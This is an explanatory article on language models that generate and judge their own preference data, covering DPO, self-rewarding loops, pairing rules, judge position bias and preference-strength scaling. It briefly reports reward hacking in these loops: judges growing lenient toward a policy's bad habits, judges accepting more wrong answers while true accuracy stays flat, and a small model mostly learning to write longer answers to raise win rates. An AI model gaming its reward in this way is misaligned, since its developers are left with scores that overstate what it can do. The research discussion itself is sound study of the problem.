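# Language models that generate and grade their own preference data, and the risk of feedback loops

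## What does it mean for a model to supply its own preference data?

A large language model responds to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, after which it is fluent and well informed but does not reliably do what users ask. They then align it, adjusting it so that its responses match what people want. Much of this work uses preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one marked. People used to choose the better response, but since early 2024 several research groups have had the model being trained do it. The same model writes both responses, picks the better one and, in some versions, estimates how clearly better it is.

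Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. They write it as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Alignment usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them through training that raises the probability it assigns to each response. This works well for teaching a model to answer a question instead of continuing the text. But the data contain only good answers, so they don't show how bad the bad ones are or which mistakes this particular model tends to make.

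Comparisons fill that gap. They are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about where the verdicts come from, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two scores:

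$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Because every response sits on a single scale, the model cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

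Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to give scores under which the human verdicts are as likely as possible. They then let the policy write responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the policy to raise the average score. Without a restraint, that second stage would push the policy toward whatever odd text happens to score highest, so the objective includes a penalty:

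$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

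### The DPO loss

RLHF requires a second network, and it requires sampling from the policy throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with both. It starts from a known result: for any reward function, the best policy under the penalised objective has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words: take the reference model's probabilities, scale up the responses with high rewards, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead, which gives

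$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy, the reference model and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

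- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy currently gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the frozen reference model.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of those two probabilities. The loss uses it once for the winner, $y_w$, and once for the loser, $y_l$.
- $\beta$ is the constant from the RLHF penalty, often a small number such as 0.1.
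- $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two terms into a predicted chance that the labelled winner wins. The negative logarithm of that chance is small when the prediction agrees with the label and large when it does not.

The two terms inside the brackets, $\beta \log \rho(y_w)$ and $\beta \log \rho(y_l)$, are implicit rewards. Each is calculated from how much more or less probable a response has become since training began, rather than output by a network.

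Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, and that training has made the winning response four times as probable as it was under the reference model and the losing response half as probable. The winner's implicit reward is $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$ and the loser's is $0.1 \times \ln 0.5 \approx -0.07$. The gap is 0.21, and $\sigma(0.21) \approx 0.55$. Used as a reward model, the policy now gives the labelled winner a 55 percent chance of being preferred, up from 50 percent at the start of training, and the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.59. To reach 90 percent, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times its value under the reference model. Spread over several hundred tokens, this is a modest change per token. But the label only records which response won, not how far the ratio should grow, which is why DPO tends to overfit.

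Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly.

In its original form, DPO is an offline method. Developers collect the preference pairs once, often by reusing a public dataset, and the policy trains on that fixed set even as it changes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between offline and online learning as one of the main differences among DPO's many variants. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) cites earlier findings that on-policy pairs train better models than static pairs whose responses come from different models. But new responses need new labels, and much of the practical case for automating the judge is that a human labelling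 team cannot easily keep up with a policy that changes every few hours.

### From human labels to the model's own

RLHF typically uses at least tens of thousands of human labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Their project at the AI company Anthropic used a model instead of people for half of the labelling. The team wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, one of which was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. They showed a language model a conversation, two candidate replies and one principle drawn at random, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. They used the model's probabilities for the two replies as a soft label, which worked much better than a hard label of 0 or 1 when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning.

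This gave them 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness still came from people. The judge was typically a separate pretrained model, not the policy. They then followed ordinary RLHF, training a preference model on both sets of comparisons and using reinforcement learning to train the policy against it.

Other groups had a stronger model do the labelling, a technique called LLM-as-a-judge. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the judge receives the user's question, two answers and instructions for judging them, much as a human labeller would. A widely used version of the instructions warns against favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. *Icon²* (2025) gives GPT-4 as an example of such a labeller and attributes the interest in self-made data to the cost of both human annotation and advanced models.

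In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University used one model to both generate and judge responses. They argued that in RLHF, human performance may limit the quality of the reward model, and that a reward model frozen before the second stage cannot improve along with the policy. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model, on a small set of human examples. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response from 0 to 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the improved model. The first round added 3,964 pairs and the second added 6,942.

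That recipe discards the size of the gap between scores. A pair scored 5 and 1 enters the DPO loss the same way as a pair scored 4 and 3. In May 2024, *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OSP, a method that retains the strength of each preference. At every training step, the current policy writes several responses, and a frozen copy of the starting model compares them in pairs. The probability that this copy gives to "A" over "B" becomes the preference strength, and a modified loss trains the policy to match it. *Preference-Strength-Aware Self-Improving Alignment with Generative Preference Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, PSO, which averages the probability over both orders of presentation. This reduces the effect of any bias the judge has toward the first answer.

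Later methods also replaced human-written prompts. SynPO, which Dong, Dong and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, has the model generate its own prompts and refine its own responses to make preference data. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, October 2025) describes SAO, a method in which one model produces all the data. A chat model such as Google's Gemma-2-9B-it plays a persona and writes a question that such a person might ask. It then answers the question twice and picks the better answer. The process repeats until there are about 60,000 examples.

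Some work in 2026 has been theoretical, and some has reintroduced a little outside information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers guarantees for the repeated process in a simplified setting where the reward is the likelihood the model assigns to a response. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard purely self-driven signals as often unstable and prone to drift. They ask a stronger model for one answer per prompt, and the small model ranks its own attempts using that answer as a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* also gives the self-judge a reference answer, in an experiment with 60,000 instructions and 600,000 pairwise judgments.

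### What "without external supervision" leaves in place

Zhai and colleagues write that OSP lets a model with good judgment improve itself without external supervision, and other papers use similar phrases. This means only that no person and no other model labels the training pairs while the loop runs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, draw the distinction using five levels. At the lowest, people judge every instance. At the highest, which is an ideal and not an existing system, the policy, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. They stress that the levels describe who does the work during learning, and do not imply that human-made objectives, data, tools and environments have disappeared.

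| Outside input that usually remains | What it contributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier instruction tuning | The ability to follow a request, including a request to judge | 3,200 human-written examples in Yuan and colleagues; chat models that others had already tuned in Yin and colleagues |
| Prompts | The situations on which the policy trains | Human conversations and forum posts in OSP; prompts that a separate chat model wrote, with human examples to copy from, in Yuan and colleagues |
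| Seed examples of judging | Practice at giving verdicts that agree with people's | 1,630 examples, filtered by human rankings, in Yuan and colleagues; an optional set in OSP |
| Settings tuned on benchmarks or validation data | When to stop training, and how to rescale preference strengths | Claude 2's comparisons on 253 validation prompts in Yuan and colleagues; an adjustable scaling factor in PSO |
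| Evaluation by an outside model | The evidence that the policy has improved | GPT-4 as grader for Self-Rewarding, OSP and SAO |

The outside help in the first row is the hardest to remove. SAO makes all of its own training data, but it starts from Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already taught them to hold a conversation, so "fully self-synthetic" describes only the last stage of training. OSP shows the same dependence. TinyLlama, a small base model, needed seed examples made from human preferences before it could judge usefully. Mistral-7B-Instruct did not, but it had already received outside help through its developers' instruction tuning.

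Evaluation grades can influence the policy without being used to update its weights, because developers may use them to choose settings or checkpoints. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, a model from another company, to decide which checkpoint to keep, so Claude 2's preferences influenced the finished model even though it labelled none of the training pairs.

### The loop

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, give a general description that covers most of these methods. It comes to four steps:

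1. Sample: for each prompt in a batch, the current policy writes several responses.
2. Judge: the same model scores or compares the responses, and the verdicts turn them into preference pairs, with or without a preference strength.
3. Train: a loss such as DPO moves probability toward the winners and away from the losers.
4. Repeat: the updated model writes and judges the next batch.

The methods differ mostly in the last step. In Self-Rewarding, each round produces a new model that takes over both the writing and the judging. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* also resets the reference model to the previous round's policy, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in any one round but not its total distance from the starting model. OSP repeats at every training step and replaces only the writer; the judge and the reference model stay frozen at the starting point.

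Where the judge does change, the same weights produce both the answers and the labels. Yuan and colleagues built their method in the hope that a model that became better at writing answers would also become better at judging them, and so produce better data each round. But if training gives the policy a bad habit and makes the judge more lenient toward it, the next round's labels will reinforce the habit. Zhu and colleagues describe the record so far as mixed, with the same recipe improving models in some settings and causing collapse in others. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) documents reward hacking in which judges accept more of a policy's wrong answers while its true accuracy stays the same.

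## How does a model make its own response pairs?

The model samples its responses at random, so the same prompt gives a different response each time. A setting called the temperature controls how much the responses vary. Choosing which responses to pair is harder than sampling them. K responses can form K(K − 1)/2 different pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 210 for twenty-one. These range from pairs with an obvious winner to near ties. Several methods also use a response that the current model did not write.

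### Best against worst

Yuan and colleagues make one pair per prompt from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of four responses. They discard the pair if the two scores are equal.

Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one widens the quality gap between winner and loser. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two random responses differ by a third on average, the best and worst of four by 0.6, and the best and worst of seven by 0.75. A judge is less likely to misrank two responses when the gap between them is wide. But the judge's errors also affect which responses it scores highest and lowest, so the real gap tends to be smaller than the scores indicate.

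The method yields few usable pairs when the judge gives most responses the same score. Yuan and colleagues trained a second series of models without the seed examples of judging. These models did not always give a score in the required format, and most of the scores they did give were 4 out of 5. With the same number of prompts as the main experiment, they produced only 541 usable pairs in the first round, about a seventh of the main experiment's total, and 429 in the second, about a sixteenth.

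A simpler method is to discard the lower-scoring responses and fine-tune the model on only its best ones. Yuan and colleagues tried this with 11,254 responses that scored a perfect 5. The resulting model won 29 percent of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30 percent, so the extra data did not help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found much the same with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Four rounds of fine-tuning on the model's top-rated responses lowered this rate from 8.7 percent to 6.6 percent, while four rounds of training on best-and-worst pairs raised it to 19.9 percent.

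### Ranked pairing

OSP gets several pairs out of each prompt. Zhai and colleagues build them in five steps:

1. The current policy writes K responses.
2. The judge compares each response with a blank one. The probability that it prefers the real response becomes that response's score.
3. The method ranks the responses by score.
4. It pairs the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on inwards. If K is odd, the middle response is left over.
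5. The judge compares the two responses in each pair directly, and its probability for the winner becomes the preference strength.

Suppose K = 6 and responses A to F score 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.25 against the blank. These scores and the strengths in the last column are invented.

| Pair | Scores against the blank | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|
| A and F | 0.90 and 0.25 | 0.96 |
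| B and E | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C and D | 0.75 and 0.60 | 0.67 |

The strengths here match the Bradley-Terry model's predictions. A beats the blank at odds of 9 to 1 and F loses to it at 3 to 1, so A should beat F at 27 to 1, or 96 percent of the time. OSP has the judge compare A with F directly instead of relying on that calculation. The judge's answer can differ from the prediction, so OSP can record preferences that don't fit on a single scale.

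The example needs nine comparisons, six with the blank and three between responses. Judging every possible pair would take fifteen. For K responses, ranked pairing needs about 1.5K comparisons, and judging all pairs needs K(K − 1)/2. Zhai and colleagues used K = 7 in most of their experiments, which requires 10 comparisons instead of 21. When they had only 200 prompts, they used K = 21, which requires 31 instead of 210. With four responses, both methods need six.

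Random pairing would need even fewer judgments than ranked pairing, only three for six responses, because it skips the comparisons with the blank. Zhai and colleagues compared the two by training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 2 percent of a set of human conversations with an assistant from Anthropic. A separate scoring model rated the results. Random pairing worked because OSP's loss treats a 70 percent preference for A as a 30 percent preference for B, so the order of responses in a pair does not matter. Ranked pairing gave better and steadier training, which the researchers attributed to its wider range of preference strengths. Fine-tuning on only the top response levelled off lower, consistent with Yuan's and Wang's results.

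In a further test in the same setting, responses from the current policy trained a better model than responses from the frozen starting model did. Filtering the starting model's responses to resemble those of an ideal policy did not work. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a changing policy explores a wider range of text. They published both sets of results as training curves without final figures and tested only one small model on one task, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

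Some evidence suggests that authorship matters less than this. In an experiment with SAO, Yin and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it on pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written and Gemma had judged. The model reached a raw win rate of 72.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 74.1 percent when Gemma had also written the pairs. However, OSP collects new responses at every training step, while SAO builds its dataset before training starts, so even Gemma's own responses become slightly out of date as training proceeds.

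### Many strengths or only the strongest

PSO, OSP's successor, goes back to one pair per prompt. The policy generates five responses at a temperature of 0.8, and the method keeps the pair with the highest preference strength. Zhai and colleagues chose this rule because they found that the judge agrees with people more often when its preference is strong. For OSP, they had wanted pairs that covered as many strengths as possible.

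The OSP rule gets more from each prompt by making three pairs from seven responses. Training on the near-ties among them leads the policy to leave some responses almost equally likely. The labels are also noisier, since a judge that gives 55 percent to one response is often wrong about which is better. Soft labels limit the harm, because a target of 0.55 changes the policy only slightly in either direction.

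PSO's labels should be cleaner, but it discards the close comparisons, where soft labels differ most from hard ones. If every surviving pair had a strength near 1, the graded loss would behave much like DPO. In practice, the strongest pair for one prompt may be much weaker than the strongest pair for another, so some variation in strength remains. Selecting for confidence is also risky because a judge with a consistent bias, such as a bias toward long answers, may be most confident where that bias is strongest.

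Some of the disagreement may come from how much data each method has. PSO uses 64,000 prompts and can get enough data by taking one pair from each, whereas Zhai and colleagues designed ranked pairing to get more pairs from a small number of prompts. No direct test settles the disagreement. OSP's pairing experiment did not include a strongest-pair rule, and PSO's main ablations changed the judge, the loss and the scaling of the strengths but not how pairs were selected.

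### Improved drafts and dataset answers

A winner chosen from the model's own samples can only be something the model already writes some of the time, however many responses a method samples. SynPO, from *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tries to get past this limit by editing the model's responses. It starts from 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. In each round, the current model answers these prompts, and the researchers train a copy of the starting model, called the response improver, to turn each answer into GPT-4 Turbo's version. The response improver then rewrites the current model's answers to new prompts, and the rewritten answers become the winners.

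In every round, the losing response in each pair is an unedited answer from the starting model. The improver edits that model's drafts in the first round and better drafts in later rounds. Dong and colleagues keep the starting model's answers as the losers because they retrain that model each round on the growing collection of pairs, so its own responses are the on-policy ones. A scoring model then removes pairs in which the improvement is too small.

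Four rounds of SynPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B from 5.4 to 32.1 percent. The researchers also ran Self-Rewarding from the same 18,000 answers, plus 16,000 examples of judging from GPT-4 Turbo, and it reached 24.8 percent. SynPO trailed after one round, at 10.6 percent to 20.1, but overtook Self-Rewarding in the second. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, Llama 3 rose from 51.9 to 55.7 percent, while Mistral 7B fell from 34.7 to 31.1. Dong and colleagues suspect that Mistral declined because they used a smaller scoring model to filter its pairs.

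Self-improvement doesn't account for all of this, because SynPO's improver learns by imitating GPT-4 Turbo and passes on some of that stronger model's habits through the editing step. The filter is also less internal than Dong and colleagues' description suggests. For Llama 3, they used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and described it as Llama 3 itself. Yin and colleagues count ArmoRM as an external model.

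Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) in January 2024. The winner is always the answer in an existing dataset, and the loser is the model's latest attempt at the same prompt, so SPIN needs neither an improver nor a judge. Yuan and colleagues point out that every prompt needs a human-written answer, and that the model can't improve further this way once it writes as well as the people who wrote the dataset.

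A model can reach the second limit early. In OSP's pairing experiment, ordinary fine-tuning had already taught TinyLlama to write better answers than those in its dataset, and training on SPIN's pairs pulled it back toward the dataset's answers. When Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 8.7 to 8.9 percent. Using the model's worst response as the loser, rather than an arbitrary one, raised it to 9.8 percent.

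Better winners help, but they are not enough. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's answers as winners and Llama 3's own responses as losers, much as SPIN would, and reached 11.6 percent. Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers alone reached 20.1 percent. The best result from these data, 24.6 percent, came from fine-tuning first and then making pairs with the fine-tuned model's responses. This was probably because the first set of pairs differed in style as well as quality, and fine-tuning brought the two styles closer before the model had to learn which response was better.

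### Making the prompts as well

SynPO and SAO also generate the questions. A model that invents questions freely will repeat itself, so both methods give it varied starting material.

SynPO generates new prompts from lists of three keywords. Dong and colleagues take two keywords from a seed prompt and a third from an unrelated one, and train the model to reconstruct the seed prompt. The unrelated keyword teaches the model to ignore words that don't fit. They then draw keywords from web pages and generate 50,000 prompts per round. SynPO's prompts did about as well as prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used public collection. With 20,000 prompts from each source, the length-controlled win rates in one round were 24.3 percent for SynPO's prompts and 23.8 percent for UltraFeedback's.

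SAO's personas are short character descriptions from Persona Hub, a collection that other researchers built automatically from web data. The model writes one question for each persona and answers it twice, at a temperature of 0.6, so it doesn't have to choose which answers to pair. Yin and colleagues say that more responses might work better but would take more resources to produce and judge. They train on the pairs with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, so length alone doesn't change the score.

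When the researchers removed the personas, 45.7 percent of the prompts were repeats, compared with 0.7 percent with them. The raw win rate after training was 72.3 percent with personas, 62.5 percent without them, and only 55.8 percent with UltraFeedback prompts. Yin and colleagues believe that the UltraFeedback prompts did worse because many of them are mathematics and reasoning questions, which the model could not handle correctly. If so, self-written prompts have an advantage because the model mostly writes questions that it can already answer and judge, but this is also a weakness. The personas also bring some outside material into the data, even though the model writes every prompt and response.

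### When winner and loser grow alike

Repeating the loop creates a problem for any method that takes both responses from the current model, because the model's worst responses improve along with its best ones. Wang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through four rounds of Self-Rewarding and had an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini, score the chosen and rejected responses. The gap between their scores shrank about ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two responses became more similar.

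The DPO gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step, shows why this matters. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The last bracket contains two changes to the model's parameters, one that makes the winner more likely and one that makes the loser less likely. If the two responses are near-paraphrases, these changes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues put a limit on what remains:

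$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the vectors that represent the two responses inside the model, and $C$ is a finite constant that depends on the pair. As the vectors approach each other, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does the gradient. The factor $1 - \sigma(\hat r)$ cannot make up for this because it never exceeds 1.

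The proof assumes that each response corresponds to exactly one vector and that the gradient varies smoothly between vectors. Real text is made of discrete tokens, so the result is best read as describing an idealized tendency. The gradient did not vanish in the experiment, since the model's length-controlled win rate was still rising in the fourth round. A weak gradient is also appropriate when two responses are equally good, but a loop full of near-ties spends its computation on pairs from which the model learns little.

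The remedy in Temporal Self-Rewarding is to take the loser from the past and the winner from the future. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The winner is the current model's best response. The loser is the lowest-scoring response from either model, which keeps its quality from rising with each round. The researchers train a temporary copy of the current model on these pairs with DPO.
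2. This temporary "future" model writes seven more responses. If the best of them outscores the existing winner, it takes the winner's place, while the loser stays the same. The researchers then go back to the current model, train it on the upgraded pairs, and discard the temporary one.

Each round of Wang and colleagues' method contains two DPO runs, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary Self-Rewarding. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates after the final round, with GPT-4o as the judge.

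| Model | Length-controlled: Self-Rewarding | Length-controlled: Temporal | Raw: Self-Rewarding | Raw: Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9% | 27.9% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5% | 34.0% | 18.1% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.6% | 38.7% | 32.9% | 33.7% |

The gains are large for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's raw win rate more than doubled, but its length-controlled win rate barely changed, which suggests that it had mainly learned to write longer answers.

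Most of the benefit comes from using the starting model's responses as the losers. When Wang and colleagues kept these losers but dropped the future model, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.7 percent after four rounds, about two points short of the full method. SynPO also takes its losers from the starting model, which gives it similar protection against shrinking contrast. SPIN instead holds the winner fixed while the loser improves, so the contrast disappears as the model's responses become as good as the dataset's.

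Taking losing responses from an older model may be compatible with OSP's finding that responses should come from the current policy. OSP's comparison took both responses from the starting model, whereas Temporal Self-Rewarding still takes its winners from the current model or a newer one. Perhaps the winner needs to be new and the loser only needs to be clearly worse. However, a model can learn to tell old responses from new ones by their style or length, without learning much about the mistakes it makes now. Wang and colleagues also note that their method amplifies whatever improvement Self-Rewarding produces, so it does not help a model that Self-Rewarding cannot improve.

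## How does a model grade how much better one response is?

A ranking is enough to pick a winner and a loser. OSP and PSO also need a preference strength for every pair, and several other methods calculate a similar number to decide which pairs to keep. This number can mean at least three things, and researchers don't always distinguish them.

### Three meanings of preference strength

- It can be the share of people who would prefer the response. Zhai and colleagues define true strength this way in OSP: if everyone compared the two responses, what fraction would choose this one?
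- It can be the size of the gap in quality, meaning how much a user gains by getting one response instead of the other.
- It can be the judge's confidence, the probability that a model gives to one response when asked which is better.

All three tend to be high when one answer is good and the other is terrible. They can differ on other pairs, as in these invented examples.

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Gap in quality | Judge's confidence in the first |
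|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe, and the same recipe with one spelling mistake | 95% | Tiny | 0.90 |
| A rhyming poem, and an equally good one in free verse | 50% | None overall, though many readers feel strongly | 0.80 |
| A sound proof, and one with a well-hidden error | 70% | Large | 0.52 |

The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one response is from how often people prefer it, so it doesn't separate the size of the gap in quality from the share of people who prefer the better response. A spelling mistake that nearly everyone notices therefore counts as a large difference.

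A model working alone can measure only its own confidence. OSP and PSO use that confidence to estimate what people would choose. This works as long as the judge has low confidence on the same pairs that divide people. On the proofs, the judge has low confidence because it missed the error, so the label is weak even though the policy could learn a lot from the pair. On the poems, a label of 0.80 would train the policy toward a taste that half of readers don't share.

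### Points out of five

Preference strength can be calculated from the difference between two responses' scores on Self-Rewarding's 0-to-5 scale. Zhai and colleagues tried this in ScorePSO, a variant of PSO that normalizes the difference. A simple normalization could divide the difference by five, halve the result and add it to 0.5, which represents a tie. Scores of 4 and 2 would then give 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.7. Whole-number scores allow only six different gaps, so the grades are coarse. Averaging several scores for each response, as Yuan and colleagues did, makes them finer.

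A bigger problem is that the judge often gives no usable verdict. Zhai and colleagues checked four models' point scores against human preferences from MT-Bench, a set of conversations on which people have compared chatbots' answers. A false tie occurs when the judge scores two answers equally although people preferred one. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Judge | Correct | Wrong preference | False tie | Format error | Correct when it chose a winner |
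|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.2% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 31.2% | 11.4% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 73% |
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 20.0% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 39.3% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 11.6% | 25.5% | 7.2% | 83% |

The researchers report an error rate of 79.8 percent for Llama 3 8B, but most of those errors are missing verdicts. The model gives no verdict on about three quarters of the pairs, and a training loop would normally discard these. Of the labels that remain, nearly a quarter are wrong.

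A more capable judge makes far fewer format errors, but not far fewer false ties. Llama 3.1 70B almost always gave a score in the right format, yet it still tied a quarter of the pairs. This is unsurprising, since two decent answers may both deserve a 4. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly suspect that point scores did little for their Llama 3 model because a scale from 0 to 5 is too coarse to separate responses that are all good.

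Keeping the score difference helps only a little. ScorePSO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.2 percent for Self-Rewarding, which uses hard labels. Neither method had seed examples of judging.

### The probabilities of "A" and "B"

OSP and PSO show the judge both responses and ask it to choose. The prompt ends just before the letter of the answer, so the judge's next token should be "A" or "B". The method doesn't wait for the judge to write one. It reads the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, and turns the two relevant ones into a probability:

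$$p(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits for the two letters. Suppose that the judge compares a response about Paris with a response about Rome, and that the logits are as follows:

1. With Paris in position A, the logits are 2.0 for A and 0.8 for B. Paris gets $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$.
2. With the order swapped, the logits are 1.5 for A and 1.1 for B. Paris is now B, so it gets $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$.
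3. The average is about 0.58, so Paris wins with a preference strength of 0.58.

The judge favoured whichever response came first, a position bias that models often have. With only one reading, the label would have been 0.77 for Paris or 0.60 for Rome, depending on the order. In PSO's prompt, Zhai and colleagues tell the judge that order should not affect its choice and that both responses are equally likely to be better, but they swap the order anyway. OSP also presents each pair both ways. When the researchers train a weak judge on human preferences, they put the better response in position A in half of the examples and in position B in the rest.

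Averaging the two orders does not fully remove position bias. Suppose the judge would prefer Paris by 1 logit if order had no effect, which is a strength of 0.73, and that position A adds 3 logits to whichever response is there. Paris then gets $\sigma(4) \approx 0.98$ in one order and $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ in the other, for an average of 0.55. The right response still wins, but the strength has moved most of the way to 0.5, a tie. When position bias is strong, the average therefore understates the judge's preference.

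This method cannot produce a format error, and exact ties are very unlikely. It also takes little compute, because the judge doesn't have to write anything. But it returns a number even when the judge isn't following its instructions. If a model assigns a probability of 2 percent to "A", 1 percent to "B" and 97 percent to unrelated words, the formula still gives A a strength of 0.67. Without training as a judge, TinyLlama chose the response that people preferred 45 percent of the time for helpful dialogue and 52 percent for summaries, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

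### PSO's correction for caution

Zhai and colleagues found that PSO's judge tended to give low strengths to pairs of self-generated responses, a problem they call excessive caution. They correct it with a linear formula:

$$p \;\leftarrow\; \eta + \frac{(p - 0.5)(1 - \eta)}{0.5}$$

The raw strength $p$ belongs to the winner, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. The formula stretches or squeezes that range to run from $\eta$ to 1. With $\eta = 0.8$, a raw strength of 0.6 becomes

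$$0.8 + \frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.5} = 0.84$$

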